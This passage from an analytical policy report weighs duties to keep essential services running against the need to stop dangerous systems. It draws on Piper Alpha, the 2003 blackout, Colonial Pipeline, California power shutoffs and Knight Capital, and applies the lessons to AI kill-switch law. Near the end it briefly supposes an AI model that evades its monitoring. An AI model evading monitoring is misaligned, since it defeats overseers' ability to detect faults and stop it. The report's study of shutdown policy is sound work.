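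The effect also depends on the size of the penalty. The credits in standard cloud contracts never exceed a month's bill, so they are unlikely to sway a provider that fears a disaster. AWS's credits also stop rising once monthly availability falls below 95%, so the company owes no more credits for further downtime that month. An operator with a negotiated contract or a strict licence may face much larger penalties.

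The model leaves out how people treat certain losses. In a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 92% of participants preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 Israeli pounds to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble was worse on average. A manager with the same preference would leave a suspect system on rather than accept a certain penalty for stopping it. But 83% preferred a certain loss of 5 pounds to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. The money was hypothetical, and it is unclear which result better describes a manager who sees a 5% chance that the system is dangerous.

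### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, went on pumping oil into a pipeline that all three shared. Macleod and Richardson, in *Piper Alpha*, a review of the disaster for chemical engineers, give the approximate times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 p.m. | First explosion on Piper Alpha |
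| 10:20 p.m. | The gas pipeline from Tartan bursts |
| 10:40 p.m. | Tartan begins to shut down oil production |
| 10:50 p.m. | A second gas pipeline bursts |
| 11:00 p.m. | Claymore begins to shut down oil production |
| 11:20 p.m. | The gas pipeline to Claymore bursts |

An emergency valve on Piper Alpha's oil pipeline apparently failed to close tightly, so oil from the two neighbouring platforms flowed back onto the burning platform. It fed a pool fire that heated the gas pipelines until they burst. Macleod and Richardson conclude that shutting the oil lines sooner would probably have made a difference, although nobody could have emptied the gas lines in time. They also think Piper Alpha was doomed once the first gas line burst. The neighbouring platforms therefore had about 20 minutes in which stopping their oil could have done the most good, and neither did so in that time.

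Explanations for the delay differ. Road Safety Education Victoria's teaching text *SS4U Module 1 Tutorial case study Piper Alpha* blames company pressure to maintain production. Macleod and Richardson blame the loss of communications in the first explosions. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the managers of both platforms were ill-prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to their own.

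Legal authority was probably not the main obstacle. BTW Media points out that the operators of the connected platforms controlled their own production and shutdown. The managers of Tartan and Claymore could stop their own platforms, although Piper Alpha's manager could not do so directly.

The platforms did not stop in the order the model predicts. Occidental operated both Piper Alpha and Claymore, while Texaco operated Tartan. If each company had weighed only its own losses, Claymore should have stopped first, because the fire was destroying another Occidental platform. Tartan instead began shutting down 20 minutes before Claymore. Two platforms are too few to refute the model, and their managers may have known different things, but the comparison does not support the idea that a smaller share of the harm caused the longer delay.

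Pressure to keep producing may have mattered more before the explosion. At about 9:45 p.m., one of Piper Alpha's two condensate pumps, which pushed liquids separated from the gas into the oil pipeline, stopped working. The other was out of service for maintenance. Without either pump, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, all three platforms would have had to shut down. The operators failed to restart the first pump and then, investigators believe, tried the second. Workers had replaced its safety valve with a metal cover that was not tight, so condensate leaked out and ignited.

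The operators therefore had a strong reason to avoid a shutdown. But the paperwork for the missing valve was in a different office, filed by trade instead of by location, and they almost certainly didn't know about it. Macleod and Richardson think it was not unreasonable for the operators to consider restarting the pump, given what they knew. In the model's terms, the operators thought p was close to zero, and an operator who believes that will carry on even with no penalty for downtime. A better system for recording maintenance would have helped more than a change in penalties.

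### The August 2003 blackout

When an electricity grid is overloaded, the safe response may be to cut off some customers deliberately, known as load shedding, to keep the remaining lines within their limits. On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, did not shed load in time. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand in the United States and Canada, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003).

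At about 2:14 p.m., the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room failed without the operators noticing. Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut down, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The operators did not begin to grasp how serious this was until about 3:45 p.m. A fourth major line failed just before 4:06 p.m., and the blackout then spread out of control. It had largely stopped spreading by 4:13 p.m.

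The investigators calculated that shedding about 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. That is 2.4% of the load the region eventually lost. If the cost of an outage is proportional to the power lost, shedding that load was worthwhile once the chance of a cascade exceeded 2.4%. The threshold would have been higher for FirstEnergy, because much of the blackout affected other companies' customers, in places such as New York and Ontario.

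Yet FirstEnergy seems never to have made this calculation. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout mainly to poor understanding of the system, operators' lack of awareness of its condition, untrimmed trees and weak support from the regional organisations that were supposed to watch the grid. Under the industry's voluntary rules, system operators were already supposed to have the authority to cut customers off, and a company had to return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing a line. FirstEnergy missed that deadline at about 3:35 p.m., before it understood that it had a problem.

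NERC, the industry's reliability body, reached similar conclusions. Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* lists what that blackout had in common with those of 1965 and 1996, including operators who could not see what was happening on the grid and had too little training for emergencies. The list does not include fear of penalties for cutting off customers.

The Task Force nevertheless recommended that legislators and regulators protect operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they shed load under approved guidelines, and state publicly that shedding load is not a sign of failure. This is good evidence that experts thought liability might make an operator hesitate, but weaker evidence that anyone in Ohio hesitated for that reason, since the operators there did not know for most of the afternoon that they had a decision to make.

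The Task Force also wanted reliability rules to become mandatory, with substantial penalties for breaking them. The two recommendations are consistent, because a penalty for running a grid unsafely adds to H, while a penalty for cutting customers off adds to F. In the earlier example, the power company that bears only a fifth of the harm and faces the $15 million downtime penalty waits until the risk reaches 25%. If it also expected to pay $400 million for leaving a dangerous system on, it would stop at 5%. Whether a penalty makes an operator slower to stop therefore depends on which conduct the law punishes.

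### Colonial Pipeline

In May 2021 a criminal group attacked Colonial Pipeline, whose network carried about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. Joseph Blount, then the chief executive, told a Senate committee the following month that an employee found a ransom note on the company's business computers just before 5 a.m. on 7 May and told the control-room supervisor, who ordered a halt. He said staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 a.m. and had confirmed by 6:10 a.m. that all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped.

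The company thus went from the first warning to a complete stop in about 75 minutes, even though the interruption was bound to be expensive. Several things made the decision easier than those in the North Sea or Ohio. The ransom note made it clear that someone had broken in, although not whether the attackers could reach the equipment that controlled the pipeline. The supervisor could order a halt without first persuading senior executives. Storage tanks along the route already held fuel, so the public would not feel the loss at once, and the first few hours of a stop would do much less harm than those of a blackout. Any accident would also have happened on Colonial's own pipeline.

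Colonial may also have had a commercial reason to stop. CNN reported that the attack had disabled the billing system and that the company worried about being unable to charge customers for fuel. Colonial said it had stopped to contain the threat. If the billing problem influenced the decision, it did so by making continued operation less profitable, and the case is weaker evidence of how an operator behaves when safety and revenue conflict.

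The company stopped the pipeline quickly, but fuel did not begin moving again until the evening of 12 May. By then drivers had emptied many filling stations, partly through panic buying. Investigators found no evidence that the attackers had reached the control systems. With hindsight the company might have kept some fuel moving, though nobody could have been confident of that at 6 a.m.

A year later the federal pipeline regulator proposed penalties of nearly $1 million, mostly over alleged failures to prepare for shutting down and restarting the pipeline by hand. The regulator argued that these failures had made the disruption worse. Such a penalty discourages stopping less than an hourly penalty for downtime does, because an operator can avoid it by preparing in advance. It also gives the operator a reason to build a fallback that would make the next stop less disruptive.

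The Colonial case shows that operators of essential services don't always keep a compromised system running. But it is not evidence that penalties are harmless, because nothing in the public accounts suggests that the supervisor faced a large one for stopping.

### What AI incidents show

No comparable official inquiry has examined an AI system that an essential service was slow to stop. The largest collection of evidence is Perez's incident study, which draws on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses from 2003 to 2026. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

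Of the 1,213 incidents that remained, 972 involved no stop, or about 80%. The definition is strict: if a company withdrew a system only after the harm was complete, Perez did not count it as a stop. The other 241 incidents break down as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by a private organisation, such as the developer | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
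| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud company | 34 |
| An automatic or built-in technical stop | 32 |

Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the 972 systems that kept running. In 340 cases, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. Technology was the more common gap, but only in certain groups: it was missing in 51 of 64 cases of physical harm and in 30 of 35 cases involving AI agents.

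Downtime penalties are most likely to have played a part in the 340 cases where people could have stopped the system but did not, which make up 35% of the incidents without a shutdown. Perez did not code why nobody acted in these cases. People may have feared a penalty, failed to notice the harm, or not cared. Incentives might also explain some of the 506 cases where nobody had the authority to compel a stop, since the firm may still have been able to stop voluntarily. The two language models that coded the incidents agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of cases before Perez resolved their differences, so the boundary between these groups is uncertain.

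The mix of incidents is a bigger obstacle. Most involve deepfakes, misinformation, biased decisions and similar harms, and the people responsible, such as fraudsters who post deepfakes, usually had no duty to keep a service running. Even if the incidents behind the 80% figure were coded perfectly, the figure would not show how often operators of essential services delay, or whether those facing downtime penalties delay longer than others.

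People also fail to stop things when they face no penalty for stopping them. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Perez also cites aviation research which found that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to and they have full authority to do so. A second attempt takes some extra time and fuel, but that is a far smaller loss than a blackout. If trained pilots rarely abandon a landing even when the rules require it and little would be lost, many operators might still be slow to stop a dangerous system after penalties for downtime are removed.

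After the death near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the escalator stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. This is only one case, but it suggests that instruction can shorten a delay that had nothing to do with money.

To isolate the effect of penalties, researchers would need to compare how long operators facing different penalties took to stop their systems after similar warnings. A regulator that changed its penalties could compare the delays before and after the change. PauseAI UK's proposed reporting rules would supply part of the data by making new kinds of AI failure reportable even when the operator prevented the harm. The reports would also have to record when staff first suspected a fault, when they stopped the system, and what they expected the stop to cost.

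## How does electricity law allow power to be cut for safety?

Electric utilities have a duty to serve their customers, but in California they may cut power to whole towns when strong wind could blow a live power line down onto dry vegetation. Regulators call this a public safety power shutoff, and they have spent more than fifteen years deciding when a utility may use one, whom it must warn and who bears the losses. American electricity law also covers operators who receive an instruction they cannot safely carry out, and government orders that keep a power plant running against its owner's plans.

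### California's test for a shutoff

Section 451 of California's Public Utilities Code requires utilities to provide adequate service and to promote public health and safety. In 2009 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's private utilities, concluded that this section and another on grid safety let a utility cut power in an emergency. Section 451 is therefore a source of both the duty to maintain service and the authority to shut it off.

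The commission was slow to let utilities use that power. The California Supreme Court recounts in *Gantner v. PG&E Corp* (2023) that the commission rejected San Diego Gas & Electric's shutoff plan in 2009 and said any new proposal had to weigh the reduced fire risk against the burden on customers. The commission issued guidelines for that company in 2012, extended them to the other private utilities in 2018 after a very destructive fire season, and adopted fuller rules in 2019.

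Under those rules a shutoff is a last resort. Before cutting power, the utility must identify the dangers an outage would create and find that the benefit outweighs them. The commission has described 15 categories of harm from shutoffs, so a utility can't easily claim that it didn't know what to consider. Afterwards the commission may review whether the decision was reasonable. It looks at the alternatives, whether the utility reasonably believed in "an imminent and significant" fire risk, and what the utility did to limit the harm.

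The rules also set a timetable:

| When | What the utility must do |
|---|---|
| 48 to 72 hours before, if possible | Warn emergency services, hospitals, water and telephone companies and other critical facilities |
| 24 to 48 hours before, if possible | Warn all other affected customers |
| 1 to 4 hours before, if possible | Warn them again |
| During the shutoff | Tell customers when power goes off, when it is about to return and when it is back |
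| Within 24 hours of the end of the dangerous conditions | Restore power, unless that would be unsafe |
| Within 10 business days of restoration | Report to the commission |

Hospitals are not exempt from shutoffs, but they get an earlier warning. The utility must help critical facilities assess their need for backup power, but hospitals have to rely on their own generators during the shutoff. Customers who depend on electrical medical equipment at home can join a programme called Medical Baseline. The utility must try to confirm that customers in the programme have received the warning, if necessary by sending someone to their door.

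Restoration takes time because the wind may have damaged lines while they were off. Crews inspect the lines, often on foot or by helicopter, and repair any damage before switching the power back on.

### PG&E's shutoffs in October 2019

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern and central California, entered bankruptcy in January 2019 facing more than $30 billion in potential wildfire liabilities. One of its transmission lines had started the Camp Fire two months earlier, which killed 85 people. That October the company cut power on a scale the state had never seen:

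| Dates in 2019 | Customer accounts cut off (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 9–12 October | 730,000 |
| 23–25 October | 180,000 |
| 26 October–1 November | 970,000 |

An account can cover a whole household or business, so each of the two largest shutoffs affected about two million people or more. Some customers lost power in successive shutoffs and went without it for several days.

PG&E had a legal basis for cutting the power, but it communicated badly. Its website failed under traffic from people checking whether they would be affected, its outage maps were wrong, and local emergency agencies could not get into the portals where it shared data. It gave no advance notice to about 50,000 customers, including about 1,100 in the Medical Baseline programme. An Associated Press investigation, reported by Carrier Management (2021), found that only a handful of PG&E's emergency staff had trained in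 the disaster procedures that California had used for a generation.

The commission penalised PG&E $106 million in 2021. According to CPUC, it deducted $86 million for bill credits that the company's shareholders had already funded at the governor's direction, leaving $20 million. CBS News reports that $12.2 million of the remainder went to customers in the affected areas generally, $6.4 million to Medical Baseline customers there, and $1.4 million to a programme that supplies backup batteries.

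This penalty was for poor notice, not for the decision to cut power. The commission examined that decision more closely in a separate ruling in June 2021. It found that PG&E had failed to identify or weigh the safety risks of an outage, and CPUC (2021) reports that Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric had also broken the commission's guidelines. The commission barred all three from charging customers for revenue lost in future shutoffs until they showed that they had improved. This makes each shutoff more expensive for the utility, but it can avoid the cost by preparing properly.

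Even a broad shutoff can miss the source of the danger. On 23 October PG&E turned off local distribution lines in part of Sonoma County but left a high-voltage transmission line on, because its forecasts did not reach the threshold for cutting that line. The line failed in the wind and started the Kincade Fire, which destroyed 374 buildings. Something similar may have happened near Los Angeles in January 2025. Southern California Edison cut off distribution circuits but kept transmission lines on, and the Eaton Fire began close to those lines. Lawsuits blame the company's equipment.

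### Smaller shutoffs since 2019

PG&E's shutoffs soon became much smaller. They affected about 2 million customers in 2019, 650,000 in 2020 and 80,000 in 2021, counting a customer again for each interruption. There were no shutoffs in 2022, but about 5,000 customers lost power in 2023 and roughly 50,000 in 2024. The shutoffs shrank partly because the company had installed hundreds of weather stations to see where the wind was dangerous, and switches that let it turn off only part of a circuit, and partly because the weather was milder.

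The notice problems continued after 2019. In June 2022 the commission's staff proposed a $12 million fine for violations during the 2020 shutoffs.

PG&E has also replaced some planned shutoffs with automatic ones. Since 2021 it has set many lines in fire-prone areas to switch off within a tenth of a second when something touches them. This prevents many fires and spares customers a planned shutoff on windy days when nothing hits the line. But a branch or a squirrel can now cause an outage without warning, and there were more than 2,000 such outages in 2022. Someone on a home ventilator may find it easier to cope with a planned shutoff announced two days ahead.

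### Liability for cutting power and for leaving it on

Anthony Gantner, a PG&E customer, brought a class action for $2.5 billion over the 2019 shutoffs. He claimed that PG&E needed them only because it had neglected its grid for decades. He did not argue that they were unnecessary or broke the commission's rules.

The California Supreme Court held in November 2023 that state law barred the claim. Utilities are normally liable for unlawful acts, but courts may not award damages that would interfere with the commission's regulation. The commission had already decided how utilities should weigh a shutoff and how to review one. Awarding damages even for necessary shutoffs would disturb that balance. Bloomberg Law's *Top California Court Curbs PG&E-Induced Blackout Liability* (2023) quotes the court explaining that utilities might then let outside considerations influence their decisions.

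The earlier model of when to stop, with its threshold of (C + F) / H, suggests how large that influence could be. If a fire would do $30 billion of harm to the utility (H), roughly what PG&E faced in 2019, adding $2.5 billion to the penalty (F) raises the threshold by 2.5/30, or about 8 percentage points. A utility that would otherwise cut power at a 2% risk of such a fire would wait until the risk was above 10%.

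The ruling gives utilities limited protection. The court left open whether customers could sue if the commission had found that a shutoff broke its rules. It also declined to decide whether PG&E could rely on a term in its tariff that lets the company interrupt service when, in its "sole opinion", safety requires it. People whose homes burn can still sue over the fire.

Gantner's complaint still has some merit. If customers can't recover their losses, a utility may find it cheaper to cut their power on windy days than to replace old equipment. Only the regulator can then hold it accountable for the neglect, through fines and the wildfire plans that utilities must submit each year. The $106 million penalty was about 4% of what Gantner claimed, and it wasn't for poor maintenance.

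PacifiCorp, a utility owned by Berkshire Hathaway, is in court for not cutting power. Over the Labor Day weekend of 2020, its managers left lines on in Oregon although forecasters expected hurricane-force winds, according to OPB's *Wildfire survivors ask Oregon Supreme Court to take on PacifiCorp case* (2026). Fire officials had also warned the company, according to Ehrlich's *PacifiCorp appeals class action ruling over 2020 Oregon wildfires* (2025). Another utility, Portland General Electric, cut power to about 5,000 customers near Mount Hood that weekend, so a shutoff was at least feasible in Oregon. Plaintiffs blame PacifiCorp for four fires that damaged more than 2,000 properties, but the company denies negligence.

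In 2023 a jury found PacifiCorp grossly negligent and reckless, and let thousands of other people bring claims based on that finding. Later trials brought the awards to $1.25 billion for 201 plaintiffs, averaging about $6.2 million each. On 8 April 2026 the Oregon Court of Appeals overturned the result because of an error in the jury instructions, without finding that leaving the power on had been reasonable.

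The Oregon Supreme Court heard the plaintiffs' appeal in early November. On 20 November it widened its review to every alleged error in the case, including the use of one class action for all four fires, according to Claims Journal's *Berkshire-Owned Utility Lauds Oregon High Court's Expanded Review of Wildfire Suit* (2026). Further damages trials are on hold, and the parties will file new briefs in early 2027. If the plaintiffs win, PacifiCorp could owe tens of billions of dollars.

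In California, a utility therefore risks little in damages if it follows the rules when cutting power, but it may risk bankruptcy if it leaves the power on. This encourages utilities to cut power, perhaps too readily. The requirement to treat a shutoff as a last resort and the review afterwards are meant to restrain a utility that would cut power to avoid being sued.

### Grid operators' authority to disconnect customers

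Grid operators also cut off customers to keep the whole grid from failing. FirstEnergy did not do this in time in 2003. NERC's North American reliability standards, mandatory in the United States since 2007, now give operators clear authority to do it. Standard TOP-001 requires each transmission operator, the body that runs a region's high-voltage lines, to "act to maintain the reliability" of its area, directly or by instructing others. The operator can order a local distribution company to disconnect customers without having to persuade the company first.

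The recipient must obey unless it physically cannot, or unless doing so "would violate safety, equipment, regulatory, or statutory requirements". For example, a local utility may refuse to switch on a line that its crew is still working on, even if the operator wants to use that line to relieve another. The utility must tell the operator that it can't comply, so that the operator can try something else. The electricity rule lists the acceptable reasons for refusing, and an ordinary loss of revenue is not among them. South Korea's exception for a "justifiable reason" to refuse an AI stop is much vaguer.

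Another standard, EOP-011, requires plans for manually disconnecting customers quickly enough to deal with an emergency. The plans must also try to avoid cutting circuits that supply loads the grid itself depends on. Cutting such circuits worsened a power shortage in Texas in February 2021. A winter storm had disabled power plants, and the grid operator ordered cuts that reached 20,000 megawatts. Local utilities unknowingly cut power to some of the gas facilities that fuelled the remaining plants. NERC has since strengthened the rules on identifying critical gas facilities. The standard does not give hospitals the same protection, so their priority depends mainly on state rules and the local utility's plan.

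Section 202(g) of the Federal Power Act, headed "Continuance of service", sets rules for power shortages rather than guaranteeing uninterrupted supply. It directs the federal energy regulator to make utilities report expected shortages, file contingency plans and handle shortages with due regard for public health and safety, without unfairly favouring some customers.

### Federal orders to keep plants running

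By contrast, Section 202(c) of the same act lets the Secretary of Energy order a company to generate or deliver electricity during a war or when the Secretary finds that an emergency exists. The Secretary can issue the order without notice or a hearing, according to the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*.

Such an order can force a plant to break pollution limits. In 2005 the department ordered a coal plant in Alexandria, Virginia, to run in order to protect Washington's supply, and the state later fined the owner over air pollution from the period. The company faced a true contradiction, since it could not obey both governments. In 2015 Congress added a clause that resolves it in four steps:

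- The order may require generation only during the hours necessary to meet the emergency. It must comply with environmental law, and limit environmental damage, as far as practicable.
- A company that breaks an environmental rule because the order made it necessary has not committed a violation. Neither the government nor private citizens can sue it under that rule.
- The order expires after at most 90 days. To renew it, the Secretary must consult the relevant environmental agency and either adopt the agency's conditions or publicly explain why not.
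- If a court later sets the order aside, the company keeps its protection for what it did while the order was in force.

The last step matters most to a company that must decide quickly whether to comply, because it does not have to guess whether a judge will later uphold the order. But the protection covers only environmental law, so it would not excuse a company that broke a supply contract or injured a worker.

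The 90-day limit has proved weak. In May 2025, just before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to retire, the department ordered it to stay open, and the department has renewed the order ever since. It has used the same authority on plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado, according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court*.

Michigan, two other states and several environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order. On 11 September, three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously ruled against the department in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). Michigan's regulator and the regional grid operator had already approved the closure after finding that the replacement supply was sufficient. The court held that an emergency exists only when too little electricity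 risks substantial harm and the department in particular, rather than the states, must act immediately. It said the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

The Department of Energy's evidence mostly concerns a long-term problem. Its sixth order, *Order No. 202-26-39* of 14 August 2026, cites growing demand from data centres and NERC's finding that the region is at high risk of shortages over the next five years. Those concerns are serious, but NERC had also rated the region's risk as normal for the 2026 winter. The order also notes that Campbell generated 1.43 million megawatt-hours from January to May. That is about 28% of what the 1,420-megawatt plant could have produced, which shows that the plant was useful but not that there would have been blackouts without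 it.

The order's better argument is in a footnote. Once a coal plant retires, its workers leave, its permits and contracts lapse, and dismantling may begin, so the government can't simply switch it back on in a shortage. If closing a plant is nearly irreversible, the government has some reason to act before the danger is immediate. The court answered that planning for such risks belongs to the states.

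The plant is still open despite the ruling. In October the department asked the full court to rehear the case, and a coalition of states led by West Virginia supported the request the following month. On 13 November the department issued a seventh order, as Walton (2026) reported in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online*. Seven orders of about 90 days each cover roughly 21 months, although the power is meant for temporary emergencies. The owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open, and is trying to recover its costs from electricity customers.

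### What carries over to AI

Much of California's procedure would work for AI with few changes. A provider could keep a list of the hospitals and emergency services that use its model, warn them first, and confirm that the warning arrived. It would have to test the list, since PG&E had records of its medically vulnerable customers and still failed to reach 1,100 of them. An order to stop a model could also carry protection like that in section 202(c), so that a company that obeyed in good faith would not be liable if a court later annulled the order. For AI, that protection would have to cover breach of contract, because the main claims would come from customers.

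The test for a shutoff is harder to apply to AI. A utility can measure wind speed, humidity and the dryness of vegetation, and forecasts usually give it a few days to prepare. After the shutoff, crews can look for damage that might have started a fire. PG&E found more than 100 instances after the first large shutoff of October 2019, which is reasonable evidence that the danger was real. In the ambulance case, the engineers have mismatched logs and a suspicion. Other experts could read the same logs as a software bug, much as Anthropic and the government disagreed in June about how dangerous one jailbreak was. A regulator could still ask whether the engineers' belief was reasonable at the time, but it would have no equivalent of weather records to check that belief against.

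Two days' notice may also be impossible, or unwise if attackers would learn of an unfixed flaw from the announcement. Emergency services would then need a fallback that works within minutes.

A suspended AI model is easier to restart than a closed coal plant in one respect, because it does not decay. If the provider keeps the weights, it can run the same model months later. The argument for keeping Campbell open because it might never reopen therefore applies little to a suspended model. It does apply to the nurses who would replace the model, because their skills fade if they stop sorting patients. Deciding when to restart is harder for AI, because a line crew can recognize and replace a broken insulator, but engineers have no comparable inspection to establish that a model has stopped evading its monitoring.

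## How do financial markets, telephone networks and process plants combine the two duties?

California's electricity regulator tells utilities in advance when they may cut power and reviews the decision once the power is back. Other industries combine the two duties differently. EU financial rules list the circumstances in which a trading firm may stop quoting prices, and California generally requires officials to get a court order before they cut off telephone service. In a refinery or chemical plant there may be only seconds to act, so engineers leave the decision to automatic sensors. They can arrange the sensors so that a single faulty one cannot shut down the plant or prevent a shutdown.

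### Trading firms that must keep quoting prices

A market maker is a firm that offers both to buy and to sell a share, so that other investors can trade whenever they like. Most market makers now use algorithms, which can withdraw in a fraction of a second when prices become erratic, just when other investors most need someone to trade with. In the American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, so many automated traders pulled back at once that some shares briefly sold for one cent.

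*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/578* (2017) details the continuity duty in EU law. A firm that regularly uses algorithms to make a market must sign an agreement with the exchange and then post binding prices to buy and sell, in comparable amounts, for at least 50% of each day's continuous trading hours.

This is a lenient duty compared with the 99.5% or 99.9% in cloud contracts. On an exchange with eight and a half hours of continuous trading, the firm can be absent for more than four hours every day without breaching it. But the exchange calculates the share separately for each trading day, so a firm can't save up unused absences, and one that stops for a whole day needs an exception. The regulation contains a closed list of these:

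- extreme volatility that sets off the exchange's own safeguards for most of the instruments in that part of the market;
- war, industrial action, civil unrest or cyber sabotage;
- disorderly trading, with evidence such as delays in the exchange's systems or many erroneous orders;
- problems that prevent the firm from managing its risks prudently, including technical faults in a data feed or another essential system;
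- for instruments other than shares, a period in which certain price-publication rules are suspended.

The Commission deliberately left out regular, planned announcements that move prices. A firm can't stop quoting just because a central bank is about to announce its interest rate, even though quoting then may be risky.

The exchange must publicly announce any of these circumstances, except a problem inside one firm, which the firm itself has to invoke. It must also publish its procedures for returning to normal trading, including the timing. An announcement of extreme volatility always lapses at the end of the day, and most others do too unless the circumstances require an extension. The AI Kill Switch Act does not provide for an expiry or a restart.

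EU rules also define a middle category, "stressed market conditions", in which prices or volumes change sharply but firms must still quote. The rules excuse firms when continuing to quote would be unreasonable. For the most heavily traded shares and some related products, exchanges must offer firms incentives that take account of the extra risk of quoting in stressed conditions.

### The function that cancels every order

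The same firms must be able to stop at once. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires any firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel specific orders without guessing. Its compliance staff must always have direct access to the function or be able to reach someone who does. Every year the firm must test whether the function still works at twice the firm's recent peak message volume.

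ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, allows the kill function to combine several switches and procedures, as long as a single decision can withdraw all the orders or any subset of them. It also recommends gradual procedures, because withdrawing every order at once could itself disrupt the market.

Suppose continuous trading runs from 9 a.m. to 5:30 p.m., and a market maker's algorithm starts sending absurd prices at 10. The firm cancels all its orders, including the quotes it has promised to keep posting. If it is quoting again by 2:15 p.m., it can still meet the requirement to quote for 50% of the day's trading hours. If the repair takes longer, it can invoke the exception for technical faults. The Commission also put both aims into one testing requirement, which says an algorithm must keep working in stressed markets and allow the firm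 to switch it off where necessary.

The exception applies only if a problem actually prevents the firm from managing its risks, so a firm that stopped for a whole day on a reasonable but mistaken suspicion might have breached its agreement. The 50% allowance does let the firm stop first and investigate for a few hours without having to prove anything.

Exchanges have a kill function too. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (European Commission, 2017) lets an exchange cancel a member's orders when the member is technically unable to cancel them, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the exchange or a regulator has suspended the member. These rules have applied since January 2018. A briefing on algorithmic trading that ESMA (2026) issued to national supervisors in February covers the use of AI, but it is non-binding and adds no new exceptions.

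### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of the country's share trading, lost control of the software that sent its orders to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how an ordinary mistake became a disaster.

While Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, a technician copied new code onto seven of the eight servers that ran its order software but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the code. When the new programme began, the eighth server ran the old code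 and kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete.

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It ended up with unwanted positions, having bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. If the losses built up evenly, which is a rough assumption, stopping after ten minutes would have saved over $350 million.

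From about 8 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the retired code, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which system was responsible.

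Knight's technicians tried to repair the software while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers then began running the old code as well. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the software when it behaved abnormally, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The firm paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

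A function that cancels unexecuted orders would have only partly solved Knight's problem, because it can't reverse completed trades and Knight's orders were being executed very quickly. The firm also needed to stop the software from sending new orders. The EU's requirement to trace each order to its source might have helped at least as much, because staff could then have seen which system to disconnect.

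Disconnecting the order software would have cost Knight fairly little. It accounted for about 1% or more of American share trading, a small part of Knight's business, and customers could have gone to other brokers. Nothing in the SEC's findings suggests that staff kept it running because they feared a penalty for being absent from the market. Like the operators in the Ohio control room in 2003, they didn't understand what was happening, and nobody had told them to stop the system while they worked it out.

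An AI law could use the same combination of a continuity duty, a closed list of exceptions and a compulsory means of stopping. A provider that suspended a model on a listed ground would know it had not breached its duty. The list would be hard to write. Trading firms had years of experience with faulty data feeds when the Commission drafted its exceptions, but few contracts provide for a model that evades its monitoring. A broad category such as "technological issues" might cover that case, but it would lead to more argument about what belongs in it. Financial markets also usually have other market makers ready to trade, whereas an ambulance service may have only one system for ranking its patients.

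### The BART shutdown

On 3 July 2011 a police officer for Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a train system serving the San Francisco area, shot and killed Charles Hill at Civic Center station. Eight days later, protesters at the station climbed on a train and held doors open, disrupting 96 trains during the rush hour. In August BART learned of plans for another protest, in which organisers would use mobile phones to direct people and report where the police were. On 11 August it cut mobile service on the platforms of several stations from 4 p.m. to 7 p.m. In a letter to customers, BART explained that crowded platforms next to an electrified rail were dangerous.

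As a fallback, the agency sent more than 120 additional police and staff with radios to the four downtown stations and the trains between them. Passengers could still use intercoms on trains and courtesy telephones on platforms. The agency restored service an hour earlier than planned and received no reports of passenger emergencies during the interruption. This is mildly reassuring, but three hours without a reported emergency is little evidence that the arrangement was safe.

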